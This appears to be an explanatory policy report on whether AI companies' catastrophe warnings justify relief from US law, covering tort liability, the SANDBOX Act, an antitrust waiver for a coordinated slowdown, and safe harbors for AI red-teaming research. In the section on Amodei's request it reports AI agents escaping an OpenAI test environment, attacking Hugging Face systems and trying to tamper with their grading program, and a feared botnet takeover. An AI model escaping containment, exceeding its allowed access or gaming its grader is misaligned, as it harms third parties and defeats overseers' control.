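# Should warnings of AI catastrophe be used to argue for relief from existing law, or for new rules?

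## What the dispute is about and which laws already apply

Some companies that build the most capable AI systems warn that the technology could cause mass deaths, very large economic damage or a loss of human control. Some of them also ask for relief from existing laws. Relief here means a legal change that would make lawful what is now unlawful, or deny compensation to people who can now sue for it. Whether such warnings are a reason for relief, new rules or neither became a public dispute in the United States in September 2026.

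On September 12 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), an essay arguing that AI companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models so that work on preventing harm can keep up. He also asked for an antitrust waiver. *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) describes this as permission for competing labs to discuss joint limits on the pace of development. Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection and competition agency, from 2021 to 2025, wrote on social media within two days that "there's no AI exemption from laws already on the books" (The Tribune, *Existing US laws can hold AI firms, CEOs liable for dangerous products*). About two weeks later she attacked Amodei's proposal by name in an opinion essay, *Slippery slop*.

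### The laws that already bind AI companies

American states enacted almost 150 AI bills in 2025, on matters from deepfakes to biased decision systems, out of more than 1,200 introduced (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026, *Mapping AI Policy*). But most of the law Khan has in mind is older, applies to businesses generally and does not mention AI.

The broadest of the laws that already apply is negligence, a branch of tort law, the mostly judge-made law that lets injured people sue for compensation. A plaintiff must show that the defendant owed a duty of care, that the defendant breached it by failing to take reasonable care, that the breach caused the injury, and that the law compensates that kind of injury. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) explain in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* that a company owes this duty, even without a contract, to everyone its activities foreseeably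 put at risk of physical injury or property damage. One of their examples is a lab that tests a model by having it write a computer worm in an environment not secure enough to contain it. If the worm escapes and damages machines around the world, the lab may be liable for careless containment.

Courts look to safety statutes and industry standards to decide what reasonable care required, and they usually treat a failure to meet either as strong evidence of breach. Frontier AI still has few settled standards, which makes breach harder for either side to argue. Causation is also uncertain when a criminal misuses a model, because courts often excuse a defendant who could not have foreseen the misuse. Negligence law covers purely economic or emotional injury only in some cases. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan argues that courts should extend the duty of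 care to such injuries when a model behaves much as a serious human wrongdoer would. Ramakrishnan also wants courts to borrow the malfunction doctrine from product liability, which lets a court infer a defect from the way a product failed. The law professor Anat Lior made a similar point to Axios for *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, saying that if a driverless car runs a red light, a court may reasonably infer fault without examining the software.

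Product liability is the part of tort law that covers defective goods. A product has a design defect if its design makes it unreasonably dangerous, even when the factory built every unit to plan. Failure to warn means the seller did not tell users about risks it should have disclosed. The parents of a teenager who died by suicide in April 2025 have used both theories against the company behind an AI chatbot. According to JD Supra's *Emerging Legal Challenges*, they pleaded each theory twice, once as strict liability, which requires no proof of carelessness, and once as negligence. Pleading both is prudent because, according to van der Merwe and colleagues, product liability law mixes strict and negligence-like standards and varies a good deal from state to state.

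Whether a chatbot is a "product" remains open in most of the country. In 2024 van der Merwe and colleagues reported that courts mostly declined to treat software as a product unless it came inside a physical object. According to UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product*, the court in *Garcia v. Character.AI*, another case about a minor's suicide, has since ruled that a chatbot app could be a product and let a design-defect claim proceed. Courts have extended the doctrine to new machines before. In the nineteenth century an injured person generally needed a contract with the seller to recover damages; an article in Lawfare traces the end of that limit to *MacPherson v. Buick*, an early twentieth-century case. In the European Union, legislators have answered the question with a directive that treats software as a product and takes effect in December 2026.

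For a few activities, tort law imposes strict liability, which doesn't require proof of carelessness. People who store explosives in a town or keep wild animals are liable for the harm that results, however careful they were. To decide whether an activity is abnormally dangerous, courts consider how large the risk is, how far reasonable care can reduce it, how common the activity is in the community and how much social value it has. Training a model that can carry out cyberattacks on its own might conceivably qualify, since only a handful of firms do it and the harm could be very large. But the case would be hard to win, because judges seldom add to the list of such activities and usually refuse to apply the doctrine to a dangerous object after its maker has sold it. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that courts are unlikely to impose strict liability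 on AI makers if they regard AI as socially useful. Without strict liability, a plaintiff would have to prove negligence in testing, release or monitoring.

Both public agencies and private plaintiffs can enforce consumer-protection law. Section 5 of the FTC Act prohibits "unfair or deceptive" business practices, along with unfair methods of competition. A practice is deceptive if it misleads consumers about something that matters to them. It is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. On Khan's reading, a company may be acting unfairly if it ships an AI agent without adequate means to detect and stop it when it goes rogue. Only the FTC can enforce section 5, so its effect depends on the agency's willingness to use it. In WBOI's *Former federal regulator says existing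 laws already apply to AI* (2026), the interview's host notes that the FTC had just confirmed an investigation of companies including OpenAI and Anthropic over risks to consumers.

States have their own statutes on unfair competition and deceptive practices. State attorneys general enforce them, and in many states private parties can sue too. California's Unfair Competition Law covers any unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practice, so a breach of another law can support a claim under it. The parents in the chatbot case added such a claim to their complaint. These state statutes also apply to companies that only use AI. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence in Health* lists state consumer-protection law among the grounds for lawsuits over health insurers' use of AI to decide what care to cover.

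Section 1 of the Sherman Act, a federal antitrust statute of 1890, forbids agreements in restraint of trade. Courts condemn some agreements between competitors outright, especially price-fixing, and weigh the harms and benefits of most others. A lab that decides alone to delay its model does not break section 1, but rival labs that agreed to stop training for six months might. In June, Felstead (2026) warned that antitrust law might prevent the coordinated, verified pause Anthropic had suggested. According to an analysis on Mondaq, a site that carries law firms' articles, the risk lies in agreements about release timing, capabilities or the pace of innovation, and is much lower for exchanges of technical information about threats.

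The laws in dispute have different effects. Negligence, product liability and consumer protection law make carelessness expensive, while Section 1 of the Sherman Act can discourage companies from cooperating, including in ways that might make AI safer. A request for relief from antitrust law therefore needs a different defense from a request for relief from damages claims, even if people use the same warning to argue for both.

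### Four positions

People disagree about whether to loosen existing law for AI companies and whether to write new rules for them, meaning duties that apply to a company because it develops or deploys AI. A person can support either change, both, or neither.

| | No relief | Relief |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **No new rules** | Existing law and nothing more | Relief without new rules |
| **New rules** | Existing law plus new rules | New rules granted together with relief |

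Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, makes the fullest scholarly case for relying on existing law alone. Dickinson sees a recurring cycle, from the printing press to ChatGPT, in which people marvel at a technology, then fear it, then legislate. Dickinson argues that the resulting statutes suit the largest companies, which have the most influence over the drafting, and settle questions before anyone understands them. Dickinson adds that judges deciding one dispute at a time under general principles can adapt as facts emerge. Lyons (2025), in *The Risks of AI-Specific Liability Regimes*, also rejects the premise that AI needs its own liability rules, and expects heavier penalties for AI use to deter adoption and favor well-funded organizations over start-ups.

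Fewer people openly advocate relief without new rules. Senator Ted Cruz's SANDBOX Act comes close to this position because it would let AI companies apply for temporary waivers of federal regulations. The *September 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and Lennett, 2025) places Cruz's framework within a broader move toward deregulation in Congress.

Khan wants both existing law and new rules. So do van der Merwe and colleagues, but they give existing law the smaller role and would probably choose regulation over tort law if they could have only one. Hyperdimensional's *Be It Enacted* proposes a lighter set of new rules, requiring developers to make disclosures and otherwise leaving compensation for harm to the common law. In *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) go further and call for a new expert agency. They argue that governing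 new technology with laws written for other purposes is like taking programming shortcuts to meet a deadline, because each one makes later work harder.

Amodei's essay is the clearest case of asking for new rules and relief together. He wants governments to require frontier companies (those that train the most capable models) to give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, and he also wants the antitrust waiver. This pairing bothers Andrew Ferguson, the current FTC chairman, who said that it "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning a way for leading firms to keep rivals out. Koenig (2026), in *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*, reports that Ferguson doubted the companies' sincerity.

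Proposals in the same cell of the table can differ widely. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, or a16z, opposes most rules on how companies build models, yet its *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation* combines a modest federal disclosure requirement with targeted antitrust exceptions for sharing information about criminal misuse of models. Those exceptions are far narrower than a waiver for slowing development. Other proposals are hard to place in a single cell. SB 3444, an Illinois bill that would limit developers' liability for catastrophic harm, can be classified as relief with new rules or relief without them, depending on how demanding one thinks its conditions are.

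### Two uses of "existing law is enough"

In January 2025 Matt Perault of a16z wrote that "there are no exceptions in the law for AI". His *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development* (2025) uses this point to argue against laws that govern how companies build models. Khan used almost the same words in September 2026 to argue that prosecutors and agencies should take action against the companies now.

Khan, Perault and the International Center for Law & Economics all want existing law enforced, but they differ more clearly on new legislation. Perault wants governments to train prosecutors and pay for the capacity to bring AI cases. The Center's *AI Regulation and the Case for a Federal Moratorium* also says the real task is to enforce existing laws, then offers those laws as the reason Congress can safely block new state rules on AI. Khan wants enforcement and legislation together, and writes in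 her essay that Congress "will need to legislate". Perault and the Center treat existing law as a reason to hold off on a whole class of legislation.

They also tend to picture different defendants. Perault's typical defendant is a person who commits fraud with an AI tool. He compares AI to a hammer, arguing that the law punishes the person who attacks someone with a hammer and has no special rules for making hammers. Khan's defendants are the companies and their chief executives. The hammer comparison is weaker than it looks, because product liability law also applies to toolmakers. If the head flies off a badly designed hammer, the person it hits can sue the manufacturer. The Center accepts that AI developers, too, can be held liable under negligence and product liability law.

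Much of the confusion comes from treating "existing law applies" and "existing law is enough" as one claim. The claim that existing law applies is well supported. By August 2026 OpenAI faced a dozen lawsuits alleging wrongful death, mental distress and other harms, according to Axios, and Khan points out that several judges have let suits against AI companies past the opening stage. Those rulings are limited, though, because at that stage a judge usually decides only whether the facts alleged, if true, would amount to a legal wrong. The claim that existing law is enough is much more demanding, because it means that existing law leaves no serious harm for new rules to address. Anyone who denies the need for new rules has to defend that claim, and it is hardest to defend for catastrophic harm. The Center itself sets aside existential risks as a matter for Congress, while Dickinson makes the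 bolder claim that the common law is ready for whatever the future brings.

### Two questions about the warnings

Whether companies use warnings of catastrophe to argue for relief from existing law is a factual question that has to be answered from what they have said and asked for. In her essay, Khan describes Amodei as moving from "apocalyptic warnings" to self-regulation, with government left to grant an antitrust exemption and talk to China. She is right that he connects the danger to the exemption, since he writes that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and will need government support. But she leaves out his call for governments to impose outside evaluators on his competitors, which is hard to describe as self-regulation.

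Whether the argument is sound does not depend on a company's motive for making it. A warning justifies relief only if the danger is real, existing law obstructs a useful precaution, companies are likely to take that precaution once the obstacle is gone, and no narrower measure, such as official guidance, would be sufficient. The case for an antitrust waiver at least fits this form, because section 1 of the Sherman Act may forbid a joint slowdown. The case for a cap on damages fits it badly, because negligence law forbids no precaution and does not hold a company liable if it takes reasonable care. Supporters of a cap therefore need another reason, such as the cost of defending unpredictable lawsuits.

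## What counts as relief from existing law

Whether a change counts as relief depends on what current law prohibits and what it lets people sue over. A company that lobbies against a proposed audit requirement isn't seeking relief, because its legal duties stay the same if the proposal fails. Federal preemption of state AI laws is relief only to the extent that those laws already bind someone. Relief can be a good or bad idea, and some of it protects a company's critics.

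### The forms relief can take

A statutory exemption makes the conduct itself lawful, and only a legislature can grant one. A federal exemption binds federal agencies and anyone who sues under the federal law in question, but state law on the same subject still applies unless Congress overrides it too. An amendment filed with the House Rules Committee (2026) in June would have created an antitrust exemption for companies that agree to delay or limit AI development to reduce security risks, if they first notified the Attorney General in writing. An exemption lasts until the legislature repeals it or the statute expires. The Cybersecurity Act of 2015, which gives companies liability, privacy and antitrust protection when they share information about vulnerabilities and incidents, has an expiry date. A bipartisan draft bill would renew the Act, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Proposed bill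 seeks to establish federal regulation of AI* (2026).

Immunity leaves the conduct wrongful but takes away the injured person's claim. Legislatures grant it, and it lasts until they repeal it or it expires. The best-known American example is Section 230, a 1996 provision that protects online platforms from most lawsuits over what their users post. It overrides conflicting state law but doesn't stop federal criminal prosecutions. *Ted Cruz Has a Detailed Plan to Loosen AI Regulations* (Kraus, 2026) describes Section 230 as part of the light-touch internet policy of the 1990s that Cruz holds up as a model for AI.

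A damages cap lets injured people sue but limits what they can collect. A higher fault standard raises what they must prove, for example from negligence to recklessness (conscious disregard of a serious risk). Illinois bill SB 3444 combines a higher fault standard with conditions. Caps and fault standards bind private plaintiffs and, if worded broadly enough, state attorneys general. They last until they expire or the legislature repeals them. A state can change only its own law, so a hospital in Ohio might still be able to sue under Ohio law over a model built in Illinois.

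A conditional safe harbor protects a company only while it meets stated conditions, so the company can lose the protection without any repeal. A legislature normally grants this protection, and its terms determine whether it binds agencies, private plaintiffs or both. California's SB 813 would have offered legal protection to developers that had their models tested by independent panels. According to Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025), the bill stalled that year, and Fathom, the nonprofit behind it, planned to try again in 2026.

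With a regulatory waiver, the executive branch uses authority from a legislature to suspend a regulation for a particular company. The waiver binds the agencies that would otherwise enforce the regulation. It doesn't bind private plaintiffs or states unless the authorizing statute makes it binding on them, and it ends on a fixed date or when the government revokes it.

Agency guidance and promises not to enforce are weaker still. Guidance that only explains what the law already permits is not relief, though AI companies may need only an explanation of antitrust law for some joint safety work. A promise not to enforce doesn't strictly meet the definition either, because the conduct stays unlawful. But if only one agency can enforce the law, its promise may protect a company nearly as well as a waiver. The promise binds at most the agency's own staff and lasts only as long as its leaders want.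 The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, used to issue no-action letters, which assure a company that the agency won't act against a product the company has described. *Rethinking the SANDBOX Act* (Nabil 2025) recounts that the bureau dropped the policy in 2022 under President Biden and announced its return in 2025 under President Trump.

### A hospital attack under each form

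Suppose a developer is careless, but not reckless, in safeguarding its model. An intruder gets past the safeguard and uses the model to disable several hospitals, seriously injuring 120 patients and doing $1.2 billion in damage to hospital property. Suppose also that a court today would hold the developer negligent, despite the doubts about causation when a criminal misuses a model. The patients could then recover their medical costs, lost earnings and compensation for pain from the developer, and the hospitals could recover the $1.2 billion. They could also sue the intruder, under today's law or any of the forms of relief, but would probably collect little.

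An exemption from antitrust law would not change any of this, so the table assumes an exemption from the duty to secure a model. It also assumes a $300 million cap on all claims combined and a safe harbor that bars damages claims.

| Legal position | What patients and hospitals can recover from the developer | What public authorities can do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Law as it stands | Full damages | Enforce any law the developer broke |
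| Statutory exemption | Nothing | Enforce only laws outside the exemption |
| Immunity from damages claims | Nothing | Seek penalties, unless the statute bars those too |
| Damages cap | At most $300 million between them | Seek penalties, unless the cap covers those too |
| Recklessness standard | Nothing | Seek penalties, unless the new standard covers those too |
| Conditional safe harbor | Nothing if the developer met the conditions, otherwise full damages | Depends on the terms |
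| Federal regulatory waiver | Full damages | States can enforce their own laws; federal agencies can't penalize a breach of the waived rule |
| Promise not to enforce | Full damages | Every authority except the one that made the promise can act |

In this case, the patients and hospitals would recover nothing under either immunity or a recklessness standard. Immunity lets a judge dismiss the lawsuit at once, while under a recklessness standard, plaintiffs who can plausibly allege recklessness may get far enough to obtain the developer's internal documents, which might reveal that its staff knew about the flaw. Under the cap, the hospitals and patients together would collect at most an amount equal to a quarter of the property damage alone, and they and their insurers would bear the rest of the loss.

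A federal waiver does not remove the damages claims, though it could weaken them. If the developer had a waiver from a federal security rule, the plaintiffs would find it harder to use a breach of that rule as evidence of carelessness.

### The SANDBOX Act

The clearest example of a proposed regulatory waiver is the *SANDBOX Act*, which Senator Cruz, chair of the US Senate Commerce Committee, introduced in September 2025. A regulatory sandbox is a program in which companies test products under supervision with some rules relaxed. The bill doesn't cover statutes, but it covers nearly all federal regulations and guidance, including regulations that Congress expressly ordered agencies to write.

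A company would apply to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, listing each rule it wanted waived, the benefits it expected, the foreseeable risks to health, property and fair dealing, and its plans to reduce those risks. The office would pass the application to the agencies responsible for the rules, which would have 90 days to decide, with one possible 30-day extension. If an agency missed the deadline, the office would presume that the agency had no objection. If an agency refused, the company could appeal to the office's director, who could overrule the agency. The director could also propose waivers himself, and as Kraus points out, he could then rule on his own appeal if an agency refused.

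A successful applicant would sign an agreement on how it would reduce the risks, and would have to report any harmful incident within 72 hours. While it kept to the agreement, no agency could fine or prosecute it for breaking the waived rules. Each waiver would last two years and could be renewed up to four times, for a maximum of ten years. The director would have to grant a renewal unless circumstances had materially changed or the company had broken the agreement and failed to fix the violation. Every year the director would also recommend rules for Congress to repeal or amend permanently, so a temporary waiver could be the first step toward ending a rule for everyone. Congress would consider these recommendations through a fast procedure that avoids the Senate filibuster.

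In the hospital case, the patients and hospitals would keep their negligence claims, because those arise under state law and the bill applies only to federal rules. The bill also bars waivers from removing a consumer's existing right to sue for actual damages. Cruz relied on limits like these when he told a Senate hearing that a sandbox is "NOT a free pass", in remarks the Senate Commerce Committee published as *Sen. Cruz: AI Policy Should Harness the Power of American Ingenuity*. He added that conduct that is illegal without AI would remain illegal with it. That is true of negligence and fraud, but it can't be true of a waived rule, because a waiver lets an AI company do what the rule forbids.

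The rules that businesses want relaxed have little to do with catastrophe. Kraus gives examples from their responses to a White House request for suggestions. The Chamber of Commerce wanted to loosen the requirement that lenders explain why they refused credit, which is hard to do when the lender uses a model nobody fully understands. Business Roundtable wanted generative AI exempted from 2011 guidance on how banks manage the risks of their quantitative models. The Foundation for American Innovation pointed to transport rules that assume a human driver.

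Cruz didn't argue from catastrophe either. He told the hearing that outdated rules hold back innovation and that America is in a race with China, which would use AI for surveillance and coercion if it won. His supporters made similar arguments. Americans for Tax Reform, whose endorsement the Senate Commerce Committee publicized, said the bill would help "make a list of every dumb rule standing in the way". So companies and their allies also seek relief without warning of catastrophe, and a legislator who stopped believing such warnings would still have to deal with requests like this one.

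Cruz's argument about China supports removing rules that slow useful work, but it doesn't identify them. Kraus accepts that deregulation can speed up AI development and that slower innovation has real downsides. He also notes that some measures to keep America's lead add rules, such as a proposal to require location tracking in advanced chips. He adds that self-driving cars arguably need new standards rather than none.

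Critics on both the left and the right have attacked the bill. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, said companies could get "hall passes" from the rules that protect the public and escape accountability. The complaint about accountability is too broad, since people could still sue for damages. But private plaintiffs can't enforce many federal regulations, and waiving those would remove the only penalty for breaking them. Dozens of public interest organizations signed a letter against the bill, according to the Center for Progressive Reform's *Joint Letter to Congress Opposing the SANDBOX Act (S. 2750)*. In September 2026, the Center for American Progress was still attacking the bill as a mechanism for broad deregulation, in *The SANDBOX Act Uses AI Policy as a Trojan Horse*.

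Nabil likes sandboxes but thinks Cruz's is badly designed. Writing for the National Taxpayers Union Foundation, a free-market group, he argues that a sandbox should teach regulators which rules to change for everybody. Cruz's version would give admitted companies an advantage over competitors that still had to follow the rules, and it lacks clear criteria for choosing applicants. Nabil also objects that the White House office lacks the expertise of agencies such as the Food and Drug Administration. Most financial technology sandboxes limit tests to between six months and two years, and he would allow AI companies one to two years. James Goodwin of the Center for Progressive Reform, who opposes deregulation, shares the worry about favoritism. His *The Rise of OIRA 2.0* describes exemptions for individual businesses as a way to hand out political favors. A ten-year waiver is hard to defend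 as an experiment, and a shorter limit with published criteria would answer much of this criticism.

The idea has spread beyond Cruz's bill. The White House asked Congress for regulatory sandboxes in March 2026, as Lennett (2026) reports in *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation*. The CLARITY Act, a cryptocurrency bill, included "AI Innovation Labs" for financial firms. In Americans for Financial Reform's *Letters to Congress* (2026), 78 organizations warned that the labs would let virtually any company using AI request waivers of civil rights, consumer protection and investor protection laws. The bill failed to advance in the Senate on September 15, with 49 of the 60 votes it needed, but WYSO's *A Trump-backed crypto bill just suffered a bruising defeat in the Senate* (2026) attributes the opposition to the bill's lenient treatment of the crypto industry.

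### Safe harbors for safety researchers

Outside researchers who look for dangerous flaws in AI models often have to provoke behavior that the developer's terms of service prohibit. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reports that several companies had suspended researchers' accounts over such work. Researchers also risk lawsuits under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which forbids access to a computer without authorization, and section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which forbids breaking the technical locks on copyrighted material.

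Longpre and colleagues want developers to promise not to sue anyone who tests a model in good faith and follows published rules, such as reporting flaws promptly and leaving other people's data alone. The developer would also declare the research "authorized" under the computer-misuse statute. It would not be the sole judge of good faith. HackerOne, which runs programs that reward people for reporting security flaws, launched a voluntary framework of this kind in January 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *HackerOne launches Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor* (2026).

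These promises make risky research safer, but they are not relief from existing law. Access with the owner's permission is already lawful, so the company is only giving consent, and the law doesn't change. This also limits the protection, because a company can give up its own civil claims but can't excuse a crime or stop someone else from suing.

In 2022 the Department of Justice gave researchers some protection from criminal liability by telling federal prosecutors not to bring computer-misuse charges over good-faith security research. The policy is a promise not to enforce the law, and it creates no right that a researcher could rely on in court. It covers testing for, investigating or correcting a security flaw, so it may not protect a researcher who studies whether a model gives biased answers or encourages self-harm. HackerOne's chief legal officer, Ilona Cohen, said in CyberScoop's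 *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* that the policy doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research.

A statute that protected this research from prosecution and lawsuits would be relief, because it would make some conduct lawful that is unlawful today. In August 2026 disclose.io, which campaigns for legal protection of security researchers, reviewed ten state bills on frontier AI in *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* and found no such protection in any of them. The case for this protection is stronger than the case for most relief that companies seek, because existing law discourages a useful precaution, researchers have shown that they will take it when they can, and the protection can exclude anyone who steals data or extorts the owner.

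### Compliance as proof of reasonable care

Suppose a legislature provides that a developer has taken reasonable care if it meets a certain safety standard. Whether that is relief depends on how much weight compliance carries. Under ordinary negligence law, a developer can already show a jury that it followed the industry's standards, and the jury can still find it careless, for instance because the whole industry was lax. A statute that merely confirmed this would not be relief, because it would leave the developer's liability unchanged.

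A statute that made compliance with a standard conclusive proof of reasonable care would be relief. If the developer in the hospital case had met the standard, the patients and hospitals would recover nothing, however clearly they could show that the developer had been careless in its safeguard. Under a rebuttable presumption, the court would assume reasonable care until the plaintiffs proved otherwise, which they could do with good evidence from inside the company. Plaintiffs already have to prove negligence, so the presumption would change little if it only repeated that burden. It would be relief if it required stronger proof than they need today.

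The quality of the standard matters as much as the legal wording. If the standard were stricter than what a jury would require, few careless developers could meet it, and victims would lose little. If companies wrote the standard or it fell behind the technology, it could protect a developer whose safeguard let the intruder in. Axios reported that Fathom, as it prepared to revive the California proposal, intended to change the type of legal protection, among other things.

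## The request for an antitrust waiver to slow AI development

Amodei wants relief from antitrust law but opposes relief from damages claims. In his second essay on pacing, published on November 30, 2026, he wrote that AI regulation should not weaken existing tort liability. The blogger thezvi quotes this passage with approval in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. So Amodei's request concerns section 1 of the Sherman Act, which bans agreements in restraint of trade.

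### What Amodei asked for

Two developments persuaded Amodei that companies had to slow down. The first was recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build their successors. He wrote that it had made progress drastically faster since about the summer of 2026. The second was an accident at OpenAI in July. According to the law firm Holland & Knight, about 1,200 AI agents escaped from the closed environment where OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. Hundreds of them attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and tried to tamper with the program grading them. The damage was small, but Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm that behaved just as badly could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

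Amodei's plan had three steps. Each frontier company would let "embedded" outside evaluators check whether it was keeping its safety commitments. Companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Amodei did not propose to halt training. He thought that even an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger, if companies spent the time on safety research.

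The waiver would apply to the step in which companies coordinate. According to Holland & Knight, Amodei suggested that the companies might limit the computing power used for training, the structure of training runs, and the use of AI to improve AI. He wrote in a footnote that some of this would require government mediation or antitrust waivers. In his fullest description, quoted in CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*, the government could mediate discussions between the labs "or at least enable" them. It would not need to take part, but it would have to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations."

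Taken literally, the request covers only conversations. Section 1 targets agreements, so the companies would be exposed to antitrust liability as soon as they agreed on a limit. Unless Amodei also wants protection for that agreement, the waiver is too narrow for his plan. AI companies have made a broader request, asking both Congress and federal regulators for an exemption that would let them pursue a coordinated slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

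Amodei presented coordination among companies as a stopgap. He called regulation of all US frontier companies the "most effective method of pacing", because it also reaches those that won't cooperate (quoted in The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*). But laws take time, he added, so companies should meanwhile set standards together voluntarily (quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*).

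Pacing had support inside the industry before September. In July more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to help develop the tools for a deliberate slowdown. Amodei signed it and Anthropic endorsed it, according to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. On the day the essay appeared, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all said they agreed. Parekh (2026), in *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’*, reports that Satya Nadella of Microsoft was also in favor, while Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia had dissented two days earlier.

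These endorsements were limited. Musk's was three words, "Dario is right". Altman agreed with pacing and promised to admit embedded evaluators, but Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that neither man endorsed the whole plan. Two days later, Altman said OpenAI would not wait for an antitrust exemption or for legislation. The next day, its policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that OpenAI had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks, according to Stan's *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (2026). OpenAI evidently thought it could do some joint safety work without a waiver.

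The case for a waiver can be set out as an argument with four steps:

1. A company that slows down alone loses ground to its rivals, and the danger from their models remains.
2. The companies must therefore slow down together, which requires an agreement between them.
3. Such an agreement could violate the Sherman Act.
4. So the government has to grant relief.

### The cost of slowing alone

Anthropic has since provided some evidence of what a company gives up by slowing development. In November it postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long and expensive stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that the company moved dozens of engineers from capabilities work to security, monitoring and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 other employees. It announced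 the delay 11 days after listing its shares on the Nasdaq. Smaller-scale research continued, so the company will recover some of the lost time.

A company can evidently slow down without an agreement and without ruining itself. But Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American labs usually trail one another by a few months at most, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Google released four new frontier models between mid-October and November 18. If a company stops often enough, a rival that does not stop will overtake it, leaving the less cautious company in front.

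Jonathan Kanter, who headed the Justice Department's Antitrust Division under President Biden, rejects the first step of this argument. In remarks quoted by Mondaq, he said that AI companies can make their products safe and secure without coordinating. He is right about a company's own products, since Anthropic can test its models for as long as it likes before selling them. But the botnet Amodei warns about could come from any lab, and Anthropic's precautions would not protect its customers from one that escaped from another company's servers.

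Whether an agreement would help depends on what the companies want. *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, a column in The New Indian Express, describes a mathematical model of a two-player race by researchers at KU Leuven, a Belgian university, and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit. The outcome depends on the gap between the players, the size of the winner's advantage, the harm from losing control, and uncertainty about whether there is a prize at all. Both players may pause voluntarily, both may race regardless, or the leader may pause while the laggard races to catch up. A legal obstacle to agreements matters most in a fourth case, where both would rather pause but each fears that the other will cheat.

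Anthropic says it is in that position. Felstead quotes a company statement that it would expect to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. It is harder to know whether its rivals would, since Musk's three words don't commit him to anything. The columnist reads Amodei's essay as assuming that China is behind and will not stop. If that assumption is right, a waiver from American law would not slow China down.

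### Whether rivals have to agree with each other

Companies can slow down together without making an agreement. Congress could set the pace by statute, and each company would slow down by obeying the law. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposes domestic regulation that would control when developers may build AI above a specified level of capability. A court could also order a slowdown. In November, several nonprofits asked a California state court to freeze the development of advanced AI at five companies (Atkins 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Suit To Halt 'Insane' AI Development*). If they won, the companies would all stop at once without needing an antitrust waiver.

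The companies may also lobby together for such a law. The Supreme Court has long held that the Sherman Act doesn't apply to joint petitions to government, even for measures that would reduce competition. This protection doesn't cover restraints that competitors agree on among themselves while they lobby. In 1990 the Court ruled against lawyers in Washington, DC, who had jointly refused court-appointed criminal cases until the city raised their fees. Although the lawyers were seeking legislation, the Court held that their agreement to refuse cases was price-fixing among competitors.

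Companies may also lawfully imitate one another. Section 1 applies only if there is an agreement, so OpenAI could read about Anthropic's delay, independently decide to do the same, and break no law. Amodei relies on this kind of imitation elsewhere in his work, in what he calls a "race to the top", the hope that one company's good practices will shame or tempt the others into matching them. But a company afraid of being overtaken wants assurance before it slows down, and saying "we will if you will" is close to offering an agreement. The second step of the argument is therefore strongest for the period before a law passes, and for companies that will not slow down without a promise from the others.

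### What the Sherman Act forbids

Courts treat some agreements between competitors as illegal per se, regardless of their effects or the companies' reasons for making them. Holland & Knight lists price-fixing, bid-rigging, market division and output restrictions in this category. Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, which requires the plaintiff to show that the agreement harms competition in some market. The defendants can answer that it also benefits competition, for instance by making a better product possible, and the plaintiff can reply that a milder restriction would have achieved the same benefit.

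A court could treat a pact to slow AI development as a "naked" restriction, one with no purpose except to restrict output, or judge it under the rule of reason. A promise by four rivals to improve their products more slowly resembles a restriction on output, and Holland & Knight think hardly any safety justification would save it if a court classified it as naked. The rule of reason is more likely to apply if the delay is part of a real joint project. For example, if two labs test each other's models and agree that neither will release a model until its test is complete, they could describe the wait as something the testing requires.

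But a safety defense is difficult even under the rule of reason, because of *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society's code of ethics prohibited members from bidding against each other on price. When the government sued, the society argued that price competition would push engineers toward cheap, careless work, and that unsafe buildings and bridges would endanger the public. The Supreme Court refused to consider the argument. It held that a court applying the rule of reason decides whether an agreement helps or harms competition, not whether competition is good for the industry, because Congress settled that question when it passed the Sherman Act. The Court also reasoned that cars, drugs, food and aircraft parts can all be dangerous, so an exception for dangerous goods would amount to a repeal of the law.

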